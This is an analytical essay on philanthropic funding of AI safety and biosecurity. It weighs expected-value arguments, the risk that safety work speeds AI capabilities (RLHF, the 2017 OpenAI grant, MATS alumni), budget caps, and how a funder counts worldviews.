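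Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a society that used its resources optimally would spend more on safety until the risk was close to zero. Thorstad objects that in the model, the danger comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about new technology. Some safety technology also creates risks, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also send one towards it. Countries also tend to spend too little on safety when most of the benefit goes to others.

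Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that matters most for AI funding, that AI itself ends the danger. A safe and very capable AI might help people detect engineered viruses or prevent wars, so getting through the next few decades could protect humanity for a very long time. Or AI might keep making new weapons cheaper, so that each century is at least as dangerous as the last. Evidence that defences are improving faster than the means of attack would support the hopeful view, and Hugging Face's use of AI against the intruders is a small example. But we can't infer the level of risk a thousand years from now from a few years of experience with AI.

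*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that longtermists don't need to know which view is correct. Suppose someone thinks there is only a 1% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% after this century, and a 99% chance that it will stay at 20%. The expected gain from removing a tenth of the present risk is

0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 2.1 centuries,

or 21 times the gain if the danger were certainly permanent. This is a good reply to Thorstad in particular, because he deliberately accepts ordinary expected-value reasoning. Someone who rejects fanaticism may still refuse to let a 1% possibility supply nearly all the value. Thorstad's model thus leaves the case for AI safety standing, but it shows how much the astronomical version depends on a belief about later centuries that nobody can test.

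### What should a worldview have to prove?

In 2016 Karnofsky reserved significant funding for worldviews that Open Philanthropy found "highly plausible". He could imagine concluding, with better thinking, that any one of them was the best guide to giving. He was uncertain partly because he saw intelligent, reasonable people reject each worldview despite knowing the arguments for it.

Disagreement among clever people gives a funder good reason to doubt its favourite worldview, but only weak reason to fund any particular rival. Intelligent people hold many beliefs that Open Philanthropy never considered funding. They also don't form their opinions independently. titotal suggests that people very worried about AI tend to seek each other out and recruit others, while sceptics may leave organisations where everyone else is worried.

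Grants can have a similar effect. Coefficient Giving says it jumpstarted the field of AI safety in 2015, and it was an early funder of MATS, most of whose alumni now work in the field. Some of the expert concern that makes AI risk look credible therefore comes from people whose careers Coefficient Giving helped start. These experts may still be right, but the number of them who are worried is not enough to justify a budget.

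A stricter test would be whether a worldview's supporters can name evidence that would make them ask for less money. Malaria charities pass easily, since a large trial could show that nets no longer work. The case for protecting people alive today from AI can pass too, because its supporters could agree to a smaller budget if, for example, developers kept very capable agents under control for many years and outside testers found no serious deception. The case based on people in the far future does worse, because no foreseeable observation will show how many people will live in the next million years.

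The standard of evidence should also rise with the amount of money. Karnofsky had tens of millions of dollars a year in mind for AI. At that scale a funder is largely paying to learn about a problem and to have experienced staff if it becomes urgent, so plausibility may be enough. Spending over $1 billion a year should require some evidence beyond the field's growth that the grants make a catastrophe less likely.

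Separate budgets can make that question easy to avoid. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's staff tried to compare grants roughly with giving cash to poor people. Where they couldn't, they often asked whether a grant was reasonably likely to strengthen the community working on the problem. An AI grant could meet that standard even if the community then achieved nothing. The 2018 buckets, each with its own bar, weakened the comparison further. Berger's 2026 letter says that Coefficient Giving has historically tried to make the last dollar do equal good "within and sometimes across cause areas", so the budgets are not completely separate. But he also wants staff to think less about such trade-offs while budgets are growing.

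Sceptics might not like the result if funders compared every grant on one scale. The weak evidence for AI grants would count against them, but bed nets would have to compete with estimates of trillions of future lives. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, nets would lose by a factor of at least 4,000. On titotal's median result they would win easily, and with a constant 20% risk the two would be fairly close. A sceptic who wants to reduce the AI budget by direct comparison must first persuade the funder that the danger is much less likely than people think, or that it will last for many centuries. Until then, separate budgets protect funding for malaria nets at least as much as they protect funding for AI safety.

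## Could AI safety funding do harm, and would that justify a cap?

AI safety funding might increase the danger it is meant to reduce, for example by helping companies build powerful AI sooner. The objections so far assume that an AI grant at worst achieves nothing. Some people who work on AI safety admit to a lot of sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action's overall effect is good or bad. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, puts the chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60%, though he says he could easily change his mind. He quotes Karnofsky, who thinks the odds of doing good are "worse than 51/49" but still considers AI safety a great cause.

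### The grant to OpenAI

The best-documented case is a grant of $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended in 2017 for OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and less from the research the grant would fund. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also hoped that working closely with a leading laboratory would give safety work more legitimacy.

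A funder can also lend legitimacy to the organization it funds. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then the benefit to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's endorsement of it as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". He thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round of funding and created its for-profit company somewhat before 2019, and other early donors might also have given more. The grant may therefore even have slowed OpenAI down, as he hopes it did. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023 that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves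 less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have taken its place.

Both men are defending their own decision, but Moskovitz's point about the money is plausible, since OpenAI had other wealthy backers. That point doesn't answer Hoffman, because an endorsement can attract staff and goodwill even if the money makes no difference. The benefits are just as hard to establish. Moskovitz says that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. But he also says that he isn't sure what he can legally share and that a board member's influence is hard to prove.

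Personal ties make the funder's own verdict less reassuring. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Amodei now leads Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, and Karnofsky works there, as he discusses in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

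### Safety research that improves the product

The most detailed account of how safety work can speed up AI is *What just happened?*, an essay by a former researcher at OpenAI and DeepMind. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give the kind they prefer. Christiano and others developed the method for language models as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. It also made the models far more pleasant to use. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large.

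Several researchers who cared about safety then worked on WebGPT, which they hoped would be more honest because it could look things up online. ChatGPT was its direct successor, and a member of the team described it to the essay's author as "WebGPT minus the Web". Similarly, at DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had come from OpenAI, helped start the company's first large language model in 2020 and then led work on a chatbot trained with human feedback. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

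Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. He also argues that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable the models already were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later. The essay objects that this kind of argument is too convenient. Safety researchers have used it to defend speeding up algorithmic progress, investment and public understanding, and if all of these speed up now, it is hard to see what would be left to slow progress later.

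The author is still not confident that faster progress has been bad for the world. The essay's stronger claim is that researchers whose work tends to produce the opposite of what they intended should not be trusted with great power. That is a serious warning for a funder who relies on their advice. But AI companies employed the people in these examples and paid for most of the work, so the history is weak evidence about a typical grant to a university or non-profit group. The clearest lesson for a grantmaker is to be wary of safety projects whose immediate result is a more useful model.

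### Training people for AI companies

Training programmes could do harm if their graduates go on to make AI more capable instead of safer. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. In an announcement, it specifies that this figure covers people who graduated before 2025, and that 10% of them have founded an AI safety start-up that is still active.

Few alumni seem to have gone straight into making AI more capable. In *MATS alumni impact analysis*, which covers cohorts before the winter of 2023–24, three people who had completed the programme said they were working on capabilities. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Even if all of the remaining 20% worked on capabilities, there would be four safety researchers for each of them, so the programme would do harm overall only if one capabilities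 researcher did more harm than four safety researchers did good.

These figures are self-reported, and successful alumni may be more likely to reply, as *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns about a 2025 survey with 123 respondents. A bigger problem is deciding which jobs count as safety. If a safety team invents the next RLHF, its members will be counted in the 80%. According to Coefficient Giving, MATS alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. Their work there may make products both safer and easier to sell, and their presence may make a careless company look responsible. In a reply to Schmied, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller accuses Anthropic of recruiting naive young people for safety work that amounts to little more than corporate virtue-signalling.

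It would be odd for Coefficient Giving to claim that these people would have entered the field anyway. It surveyed several hundred people who work on AI safety, and over 60% named a specific fieldbuilding project as one of the most important influences on their choice, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, argues that someone who brings several good people into the field can achieve more than she would by doing the research herself, which it calls a "multiplier effect". But if the field speeds up AI more than it makes AI safer, a successful training programme multiplies the harm.

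### Attention and political opposition

Warning people about powerful AI can also make them want to build it. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes the forum writers Habryka and Ben Pace, who think the communities behind AI safety played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably brought advanced AI closer. They would feel better about a world without the three companies, though they are unsure. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the quotation, accepts their account of the influence but sees it more favourably.

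Anyone who blames the early warnings for the AI companies should also credit the warnings for the researchers who now test those companies' models. This harm, if it was one, is mostly in the past, because investors don't need a charity to tell them that AI is important. According to *What just happened?*, investment in AI made up 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025.

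Political opposition is a more current worry. Schmied fears that activists could turn people against the cause and that badly designed regulation could increase the danger. Moskovitz thinks some grants damage the wider movement's reputation. For example, research on whether AI systems can have minds may lead people to think AI safety is about machines coming to life, as in the film *Terminator*.

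Neither gives an example of a grant that provoked a political backlash. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, argues that the fear has made campaigners too timid. His organisation, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 supported its campaign about extinction risk and binding regulation. These figures show that open talk of extinction can win politicians over, at least in Britain. They don't show how many others such talk put off, or whether the same approach would work in a country where AI had become a party issue.

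Other possible harms are even harder to estimate. Schmied suggests that efforts to keep AI under human control might help a human dictator take power, which could be even worse than rule by AI. They might also involve mistreating AI systems, if those systems matter morally. titotal adds in a reply that fear of AI could lead someone to violence, or distract from a threat that turns out to be more pressing.

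### How much does doubt weaken the case?

Suppose a grant does good worth V with probability p, and otherwise does an equal amount of harm. Its expected value is

pV − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V.

At Schmied's 60%, this is 0.2V, a fifth of what the grant would be worth if it were certain to help. The table applies the formula to two earlier comparisons with bed nets. One uses Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of the number of future people. The other counts only people alive today and assumes a 5% risk from AI and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. Both columns treat nets as certain to help.

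| Chance that AI grants help | Expected value | Value compared with nets, counting future people | Value compared with nets, counting only present people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | V | 4,000 times | 22 times |
| 60% | 0.2V | 800 times | 4.4 times |
| 55% | 0.1V | 400 times | 2.2 times |
| 51% | 0.02V | 80 times | 0.44 times |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubt about whether AI grants do good or harm matters little to a longtermist, who should prefer them to bed nets if the probability that they do good is above 50.0125%. It matters much more to someone who counts only present people, because she needs that probability to be at least 52.3%. Karnofsky's odds are lower than that, so if they are right, she should fund nets.

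The formula requires a single number for p, and the evidence may not support one. If a funder can say only that p is between 0.45 and 0.65, the expected value is between −0.1V and 0.3V. Higher stakes then no longer strengthen the case for funding, because V multiplies the possible loss as well as the possible gain. Philosophers call a person clueless when she has no basis for saying which of her options would have better consequences overall.

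Anthony DiGiovanni defends a view of this kind in his replies to Schmied. He argues that we can think of only a tiny, biased sample of an action's effects, so even if the effects we know about are good on balance, we can infer little about the rest. Schmied thinks we know enough to make reasonable guesses, though he admits he has not set out his objections in full. They were mostly discussing much stranger effects, such as those on beings who might be simulating our world, but the argument applies to ordinary grants too. For instance, researchers who worked on RLHF to make AI safer may not have foreseen how much it would help companies sell chatbots.

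Cluelessness still doesn't imply a cap on funding. A funder who uses the middle of the range, 0.55, should keep funding AI safety, while one who goes by the worst case should stop altogether. If cluelessness means that neither choice is better, any amount is permissible. These doubts might lead Coefficient Giving to find the longtermist case less credible and give it a smaller share, but only because it has already decided to divide its money according to credibility.

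### What would justify a cap?

If the chances of helping and of hurting are the same for every dollar, the last million is as good a bet as the first, and a funder should spend either everything or nothing. A cap makes sense only if something changes as spending rises or as time passes.

One possibility is that harm grows faster than benefit. Suppose that spending S million dollars does 10√S units of good and S/2 units of harm:

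| Spending ($ million) | Benefit | Harm | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 225 | 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 900 | 300 | 450 | −150 |

The next million adds about 5/√S of benefit and 0.5 of harm. These are equal when S is 100, so the best budget is $100 million. At $400 million, total harm equals total benefit. If a billion times as many lives depended on AI, both benefit and harm would be a billion times greater, so the best budget would still be $100 million. A longtermist would have to accept this limit too, though she could give the rest of her money to biosecurity.

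It is hard to know where to set the cap. If the harm were half as great, at S/4, the best budget would be four times as large. Nobody can measure the harm of AI safety grants to within a factor of two, so this argument can support having a cap but not a specific amount.

Some of the harms probably grow with the budget. Safety organisations can hire only so many people, and once those jobs are filled, more trainees may take other jobs at AI companies. A dominant funder can also spread its mistakes through an entire field, and 80,000 Hours describes Coefficient Giving as the largest funder of AI safety work. Moskovitz would like a more diverse group of donors to share the burdens, including the non-financial ones. That would reduce one funder's influence without reducing total funding.

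But the best-documented harms had little to do with the size of the budget. The OpenAI grant was a single decision, made when Open Philanthropy gave little to AI, and the 2025 AI budget was more than ten times the size of the whole grant. A larger budget might also prevent some harm by funding jobs for safety researchers outside AI companies.

Risk aversion is another possible reason for a cap. The risk Karnofsky accepted in 2016 was of accomplishing very little, not of doing harm. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Open Philanthropy was "a little bit conservative" about negative effects, although it did not try to avoid harm at all costs. He also preferred work that would be very good if his views on AI were right and not too bad if they were wrong.

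Suppose a funder counts harm twice as heavily as good. A grant with a 60% chance of helping is then worth

0.6V − 2 × 0.4V = −0.2V,

and she should reject it. She should accept only grants with more than a two-thirds chance of helping. This is a stricter standard for each grant, and it still doesn't limit the total. For that, her caution has to increase with the size of the bet, like that of someone who would stake $10 on a slightly favourable coin but not her house.

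A cautious funder should stay away from doubtful AI grants if she wants above all to avoid causing a disaster herself. But if she wants the disaster not to happen, whoever causes it, she may have reason to spend more on a grant that has a 60% chance of making it less likely.

The last possibility is that the funder will learn more if it waits. If it makes the grant now, the expected value is 0.2V. If it could find out first whether the grant was harmful, it would make it only when it was good, for an expected value of 0.6V. A test that gave the right answer only 80% of the time would still be worth having:

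0.6 × 0.8V − 0.4 × 0.2V = 0.4V.

Waiting for this test would be better unless the delay destroyed more than half the grant's value, which it might if advanced AI is close.

The OpenAI grant shows how slow such learning can be. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a thorough one after three, to judge whether OpenAI was helping to reduce the risk or was starting to with the funder's help. Nine years after the grant, people still disagree. Some questions are easier to answer, such as whether a programme's graduates work on safety or capabilities, but a funder usually has to make a few grants to find out. The value of learning is therefore a good reason to start small and expand in stages, but not to set a permanent limit.

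### Are the alternatives any clearer?

A cap on AI funding would move money to other grants, whose long-run effects are also unknown. Coefficient Giving funds economic growth, for example, which lifts people out of poverty but might also bring dangerous technologies sooner. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he did not know whether more growth would be good or bad for the long-term future. He thought most attempts to influence the distant future were very unpredictable, but unlike the critics of AI funding, he took this as a reason to concentrate on the few risks that seemed serious, near and possible to reduce, with AI the leading one.

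This is a good reply to a longtermist who wants to move money from AI to health or growth, because she would be exchanging one set of unknown effects for another. It is much weaker against a near-termist, because we don't know whether AI grants will help or harm people in the next few decades, and we have no such doubt about bed nets.

Another reply is that funders should respond to bad grants by choosing better ones, not by spending less. Coefficient Giving says it spreads its AI giving across different approaches and supports work that seems "robustly good across many different futures". For example, testing models for dangerous behaviour seems less likely to speed up AI than paying a laboratory to build a better chatbot. A funder that can tell the two apart should fund only the testing, whatever its total budget.

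But *What just happened?* argues that researchers have stretched the term "alignment research" so far that it no longer describes work that is robustly good. Karnofsky, whom Schmied quotes, adds that even purely technical research influences policy, because governments respond to how solvable the problem looks, and that almost any policy could backfire. To the extent that these claims are right, funders can screen out the obvious mistakes but will still be quite uncertain about every remaining grant. Even so, grants in this field differ enough that a blanket cap is a crude remedy, since it can exclude a promising project and still let a dangerous one be funded.

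Declining a grant has consequences too. By Moskovitz's account, if Open Philanthropy had turned OpenAI down, OpenAI would still have existed, with a different member on its board. A foundation that left the field today would leave more of the safety research to companies that profit from releasing their models. Still, many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Someone who holds that view can reasonably demand more confidence before making an AI grant than before declining one, but should be equally strict about growth grants that might speed up AI.

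## Who decides what counts as one worldview, and why does AI risk share a budget with biosecurity?

A funder that divides its money among worldviews first has to decide how many there are. Coefficient Giving has four, and treats AI and biosecurity as parts of the same one. If every worldview got an equal share, the two causes would get 25% of the money between them. If Coefficient Giving counted them separately, it would have five worldviews, and the two causes' combined share would rise to 40%, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI or pandemics.

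AI might not gain from becoming a separate worldview. In 2025 it received about 84% of the money that Coefficient Giving committed to the two causes. If they shared a quarter of the budget in that proportion, AI would get 21% of the total and biosecurity 4%. As separate worldviews they would get 20% each, so only biosecurity would gain. Supporters of other causes could also ask for a second share. If global health became two worldviews, one for longer lives and one for higher incomes, the combined share of AI and biosecurity would fall from 40% to 33%.

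### Does weighting by credence help?

Coefficient Giving doesn't give each worldview an equal share, and weighting by credence removes part of the problem. Suppose a funder has 40% credence in the catastrophic-risk worldview and 20% in each of the other three. If she splits the first into an AI worldview at 25% and a biosecurity worldview at 15%, the two together still get 40% of the budget. Credences in mutually exclusive views must add up to 100%, so splitting a view cannot raise its total.

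But these worldviews don't exclude one another. Someone can think that AI and pandemics are both serious threats and that malaria nets are a good buy. Coefficient Giving says it goes by "how credible or well-supported" it finds each worldview, which sounds more like a score than a probability. Suppose AI and biosecurity share one of four worldviews, and each worldview scores 50 out of 100. The two causes together then get a quarter of the money. If they were judged separately, each might also score 50, because evidence for one threat is not evidence against the other. There would then be five equal scores, and the two causes together would get 40%.

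Even when the credences are true probabilities, minimum allocations make the budget depend on how worldviews are counted. Suppose the funder guarantees each worldview 10% and divides the rest by credence. With four worldviews, the guarantees take 40% of the budget, and a catastrophic-risk worldview with a credence of 0.4 gets 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 34%. If that worldview is split into AI and biosecurity, making five, the two together get 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 40%.

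| How the funder divides the money | AI and biosecurity as one worldview | As two worldviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 25% | 40% |
| By credence | 40% | 40% |
| By scores for credibility, all equal | 25% | 40% |
| 10% for each worldview, the rest by credence | 34% | 40% |

Open Philanthropy's 10% minimum for "straightforward charity" only raised the share if it would otherwise have been lower, but a minimum of this kind also rewards splitting a worldview in two. If it applied to every worldview, one with 12% credence would get 12% of the budget, while two halves with 6% credence each would get 10% each, or 20% in total.

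Splitting a worldview in two could raise or lower its share of the money under two other methods that Open Philanthropy mentioned in 2018. In its example of 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in B, minimax relative concession gave A half the money. If A were split into two worldviews that wanted different grants, each of the three worldviews would get a third, so A's supporters would get 67% in total. Variance normalisation gave A 88%, but would give its two halves only 84% combined.

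Minimum allocations are easiest to defend on practical grounds. Open Philanthropy suggested that the first money spent on a worldview, enough to hire staff and make the very best grants, might do an unusual amount of good. AI and biosecurity need different specialists, so it makes sense to guarantee each a team. But that argument depends mostly on how many fields there are, not on how many philosophical outlooks lie behind them.

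### The same problem in moral philosophy

Philosophers face this difficulty when they ask what to do if you are unsure which moral theory is right. One answer, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory you find most credible. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, object that this makes the right choice depend on how we count theories. In their example, Sophie can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it, so My Favourite Theory implies that she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different forms and gives each 30% credence. Both forms require the killing, but My Favourite Theory now implies that she should not kill, because the theory that forbids it has the highest credence, at 40%.

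To prevent this, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed that two theories count as versions of the same theory only if you are certain you will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill and Ord reply with the case of Tracy, who is almost sure that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more, so her belief is spread over 98 versions of this view, with 1% credence in each. The versions agree about the choice in front of her but might disagree in some rare case, so they count as different theories. Tracy then has to follow utilitarianism, in which she has only 2% credence.

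Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that the example relies on one of two assumptions. The first is that Tracy should do whatever is most likely to be right, but following that rule can lead her through a circle of choices that leaves her worse off. The second is that the 98 versions obviously belong together, but then there must be a good reason for grouping them, which defenders of My Favourite Theory could use too. He also suggests that a bias against theories containing an arbitrary number may be fair, because arbitrariness is a fault in a theory. But he rejects My Favourite Theory on other grounds.

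MacAskill and Ord prefer to multiply the credence in each theory by the strength of the reasons it gives, and add up the results. Splitting a theory in two doesn't change the total, so nobody has to decide where one theory ends and the next begins. But they recommend this method only when the theories share a common scale. Coefficient Giving thinks its worldviews are incommensurable, so it can't use this method and has to defend its list of worldviews.

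Gustafsson and Torpman's rule would make that list too long to use. Open Philanthropy noted in 2018 that two people might agree about the moral weight of cows but disagree about chickens, or agree about chickens but disagree about fish. Each disagreement could change a grant, so each combination of views would count as a separate worldview. To get a usable list, the funder has to group together people who disagree and choose which disagreements to ignore.

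### How the list changed

In 2018 Open Philanthropy built its list of worldviews by asking whether animals count morally and whether to judge grants by their effects on the distant future. The answers give four combinations, but it merged the two longtermist ones, leaving three worldviews. It thought longtermists would recommend nearly the same grants whether or not they counted animals, because both groups could use the same measure, the odds that civilisation reaches a wise, capable and secure state.

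Under equal shares, the merger would have cut longtermism from 50% of the money to 33%. That didn't happen in practice, because Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% for longtermist giving anyway. But the two groups don't always agree. For example, work to make advanced AI systems give weight to the interests of animals could matter enormously to one group and very little to the other. As such work becomes practical, the reason for merging them gets weaker.

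Open Philanthropy also reserved money for scientific research in 2018, but did not call science a worldview. It gave practical reasons for the reserve, such as keeping top scientists as advisers, and said the benefits were not confined to any one worldview. By 2025 Scientific and Technological Progress had become a separate worldview, but the policy work that received a similar reserve in 2018 had not.

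The four current worldviews are different kinds of thing:

- Animal-Inclusive is a moral view about who counts.
- Global Health and Wellbeing is mainly a method, since it favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains.
- Scientific and Technological Progress is a theory about how change happens, through improvements that build on one another.
- Global Catastrophic Risk is closest to a cause, because it groups grants by the kind of disaster they are meant to prevent.

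Coefficient Giving acknowledges that its worldviews combine moral priorities with theories of change, kinds of evidence and timescales, and that its list is not exhaustive. Karnofsky's original definition also allowed for such mixtures. The problem is that the same grant can fit several worldviews. Coefficient Giving supported late-stage trials of the R21 malaria vaccine, which both advanced science and offered a way to save poor children. Open Philanthropy's investment in Impossible Foods, which makes meat substitutes, was mostly meant to help animals but also paid for research.

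The boundaries between worldviews also don't follow the deepest disagreements about value. Global Health and Wellbeing covers both raising incomes and extending lives, although Coefficient Giving says there is no clear or universally accepted answer to how to weigh one against the other. Health and science are separate worldviews even though their supporters may want the same thing, longer and better human lives. Incommensurability is a poor reason to separate vaccines from the science that produces them, though it is a good reason to separate human causes from animal ones.

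### Chappell's alternative

The philosopher Richard Chappell proposed a different list in 2024. He thought the bucket for near-termists who count only humans had no sound philosophical basis. If all that matters is reducing suffering soon, huge numbers of shrimp might take priority over poor people, and he saw no good reason to exclude animals merely because of their species. He wanted to keep funding global health, but for a better reason. He suggested three buckets:

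- **Pure suffering reduction** would mostly fund animal welfare.
- **Reliable global capacity growth** would fund health and development, because healthy, educated people go on to help others and solve later problems.
- **High-impact long shots** would fund AI safety and other speculative attempts to improve the long-term future.

Under this scheme a funder asks how far to trust speculative estimates, and how the total value of improving human lives, including the good those people later do, compares with the value of relieving suffering. It no longer has to ask whether animals or future people count. Chappell thinks reasonable people can be much more uncertain about the new questions. Some human causes would change buckets. Pain relief for fetuses, or for people at the end of their lives, would have to compete with animal welfare because it does little for humanity's future capacity.

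Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the second bucket would not produce anything like the present health portfolio. A funder who wanted to build capacity would spend more on education and favour people who are likely to contribute more, which might mean giving up on those in extreme poverty. If a larger population is good, paying for more births might be cheaper than preventing infant deaths, because few funders have tried it. If it isn't, there is less reason to focus on infant deaths.

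Chappell replied that the much lower cost of saving a life in poor countries probably outweighs any difference in what people later contribute. He considered preventing infant deaths an extremely cheap way to increase human capacity, and knew of no proven, cheap way to raise birth rates. Shah answered that Chappell was proposing to replace global health work while presenting the change as a better account of the same work. He said he had not called the new priorities bad.

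Shah's objection is strong. GiveWell looks for charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar, but a funder would need other measures to find the charities that do the most for later generations. Chappell wasn't sure such measures exist and was willing to use years of healthy life instead, with a few exceptions. Another participant pointed out that his scheme also leaves out the reason many donors cite for funding health, which is that saving a person's life is good in itself.

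For AI, though, Chappell's list has an advantage over the official one. It puts AI safety in a separate bucket because the estimates are speculative, which is the main reason people distrust them. The funder would also have to reconsider that placement as the evidence changed, since a cause with solid evidence would no longer be a long shot.

Dividing causes by how speculative they are might separate AI from biosecurity. Chappell thought it unclear where to draw the line between reliable and speculative work, and saw a case for dividing the speculative causes into moderate and extreme. He described pandemic preparedness as far more robust than work on AI risk, but with a lower expected value. Another commenter suggested keeping the familiar causes (health, non-human suffering and catastrophic risk) and dividing each into "grounded" and "speculative" work. The commenter classed pandemic prevention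 as grounded and an attack by a hostile, extremely powerful AI as speculative. If the six categories received equal shares, each would get about 17% of the budget.

### What AI and biosecurity have in common

The best argument for a shared budget is that supporters of both causes want to prevent the same outcomes. They can compare grants by how much each reduces the chance of a global catastrophe, without first agreeing on the moral value of chickens or of people who may never exist. Their disagreements about which threat is greater are mostly about facts, which a funder can handle by assigning probabilities.

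Some moral views still favor work on AI risk over biosecurity. Open Philanthropy mentioned in 2018 that a longtermist might focus on preventing a vast future full of suffering. She would care a great deal about the goals of powerful AI systems, but would have much less reason to prevent extinction by a pandemic, because extinction would also prevent the future she fears. Most supporters of both causes don't hold this view, so it is a weak reason for separate budgets.

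The difference in evidence is larger. Everyone accepts that pandemics happen, and planners can learn from the recent example of COVID-19. The biosecurity plan Coefficient Giving describes is also quite concrete: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings and infrastructure that resist the spread of disease, systems that can detect any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures. Engineers can test whether a respirator filters the air, and a funder can count how many are in storage. For AI, Coefficient Giving says it has no single theory of how to make things go well. Researchers can test today's models, but they don't know how far the results will apply to much more capable ones.

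The worst biological risks may be nearly as speculative as the worst risks from AI, although the defences against them are easier to test. COVID-19 is a precedent for a pandemic that kills millions of people, but not for one that ends civilisation. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team also works on mirror bacteria, which nobody has ever made. These microbes would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognise them.

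AI risk and biosecurity also overlap. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen, so a respirator could protect people from one kind of AI catastrophe, and a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon belongs to both fields. With a shared budget, staff can decide whether that test is worth funding without having to decide which cause's budget should pay for it.

### Would a single standard send everything to AI?

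Greaves and MacAskill's figures suggest that AI grants are thousands of times as good as biosecurity grants. If so, AI would take nearly the whole shared budget. With a smaller advantage, diminishing returns would leave more for biosecurity. At Karnofsky's rate of diminishing returns, if AI grants do v times as much good as biosecurity grants at the same level of spending, AI should get v^1.43 times as much money. Biosecurity would then get 3.6% of the shared budget if AI had a tenfold advantage, and about 0.14% if AI had a hundredfold advantage.

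The formula also works backwards. In 2025 AI received 5.4 times as much as biosecurity, which is the best split if AI's advantage is

5.4^0.699 ≈ 3.3.

| Year | AI | Biosecurity | AI's share of the two | Advantage that would make this the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168M | $30M | 85% | 3.3 times |
| 2025 | $351M | $65M | 84% | 3.3 times |
| 2026 | over $1B expected | over $150M by September | about 87% | about 3.8 times |

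The table shows that Coefficient Giving isn't acting as if AI grants were thousands of times better than biosecurity grants, even where it has a common scale and no need for worldview diversification. It doesn't show that anyone there believes AI grants are about three times as good, because the calculation assumes that returns fall equally fast in both fields and ignores money from other funders. The 2026 row also compares a full-year forecast with nine months of biosecurity grants, and shortages of staff and projects probably shaped the split as well.

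Doubt about whether AI grants do good or harm is another reason for the funder to split its money between AI risk and biosecurity. Suppose AI grants would be ten times as good as biosecurity grants if they were certain to help, but they have a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. Their expected value is then only twice that of biosecurity grants, and biosecurity's share of the budget rises from 3.6% to 27%. Biosecurity work can also backfire, for instance by drawing attention to dangerous experiments, so 27% is probably too high on these assumptions.

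Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, oversees its work on global catastrophic risks and is partly responsible for the split. Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme. Outside donors can support either fund alone, and Good Ventures makes the final decisions about its own money.

Staff who compare AI with biosecurity still have to rely on judgement, because nobody can measure how much either kind of grant lowers the risk. But under a shared budget, they do compare the two. If biosecurity were a separate worldview with its own standard, neither field's supporters would have to show that their last grant was as good as the other field's next one.

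### Is an AI catastrophe a low-probability event?

Coefficient Giving says its catastrophic-risk worldview focuses on "low-probability but high-impact events". That description fits an asteroid strike, but many people who work on AI risk would not describe AI that way. Ord put the risk from AI at 10% over a century, and some people think a catastrophe is more likely than not. They would fund AI safety to prevent something they consider likely.

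The phrase is easier to defend if it refers to a single year, since Ord's 10% averages about 0.1% a year. Someone who expects most of the danger to come within a decade would put the yearly risk much higher.

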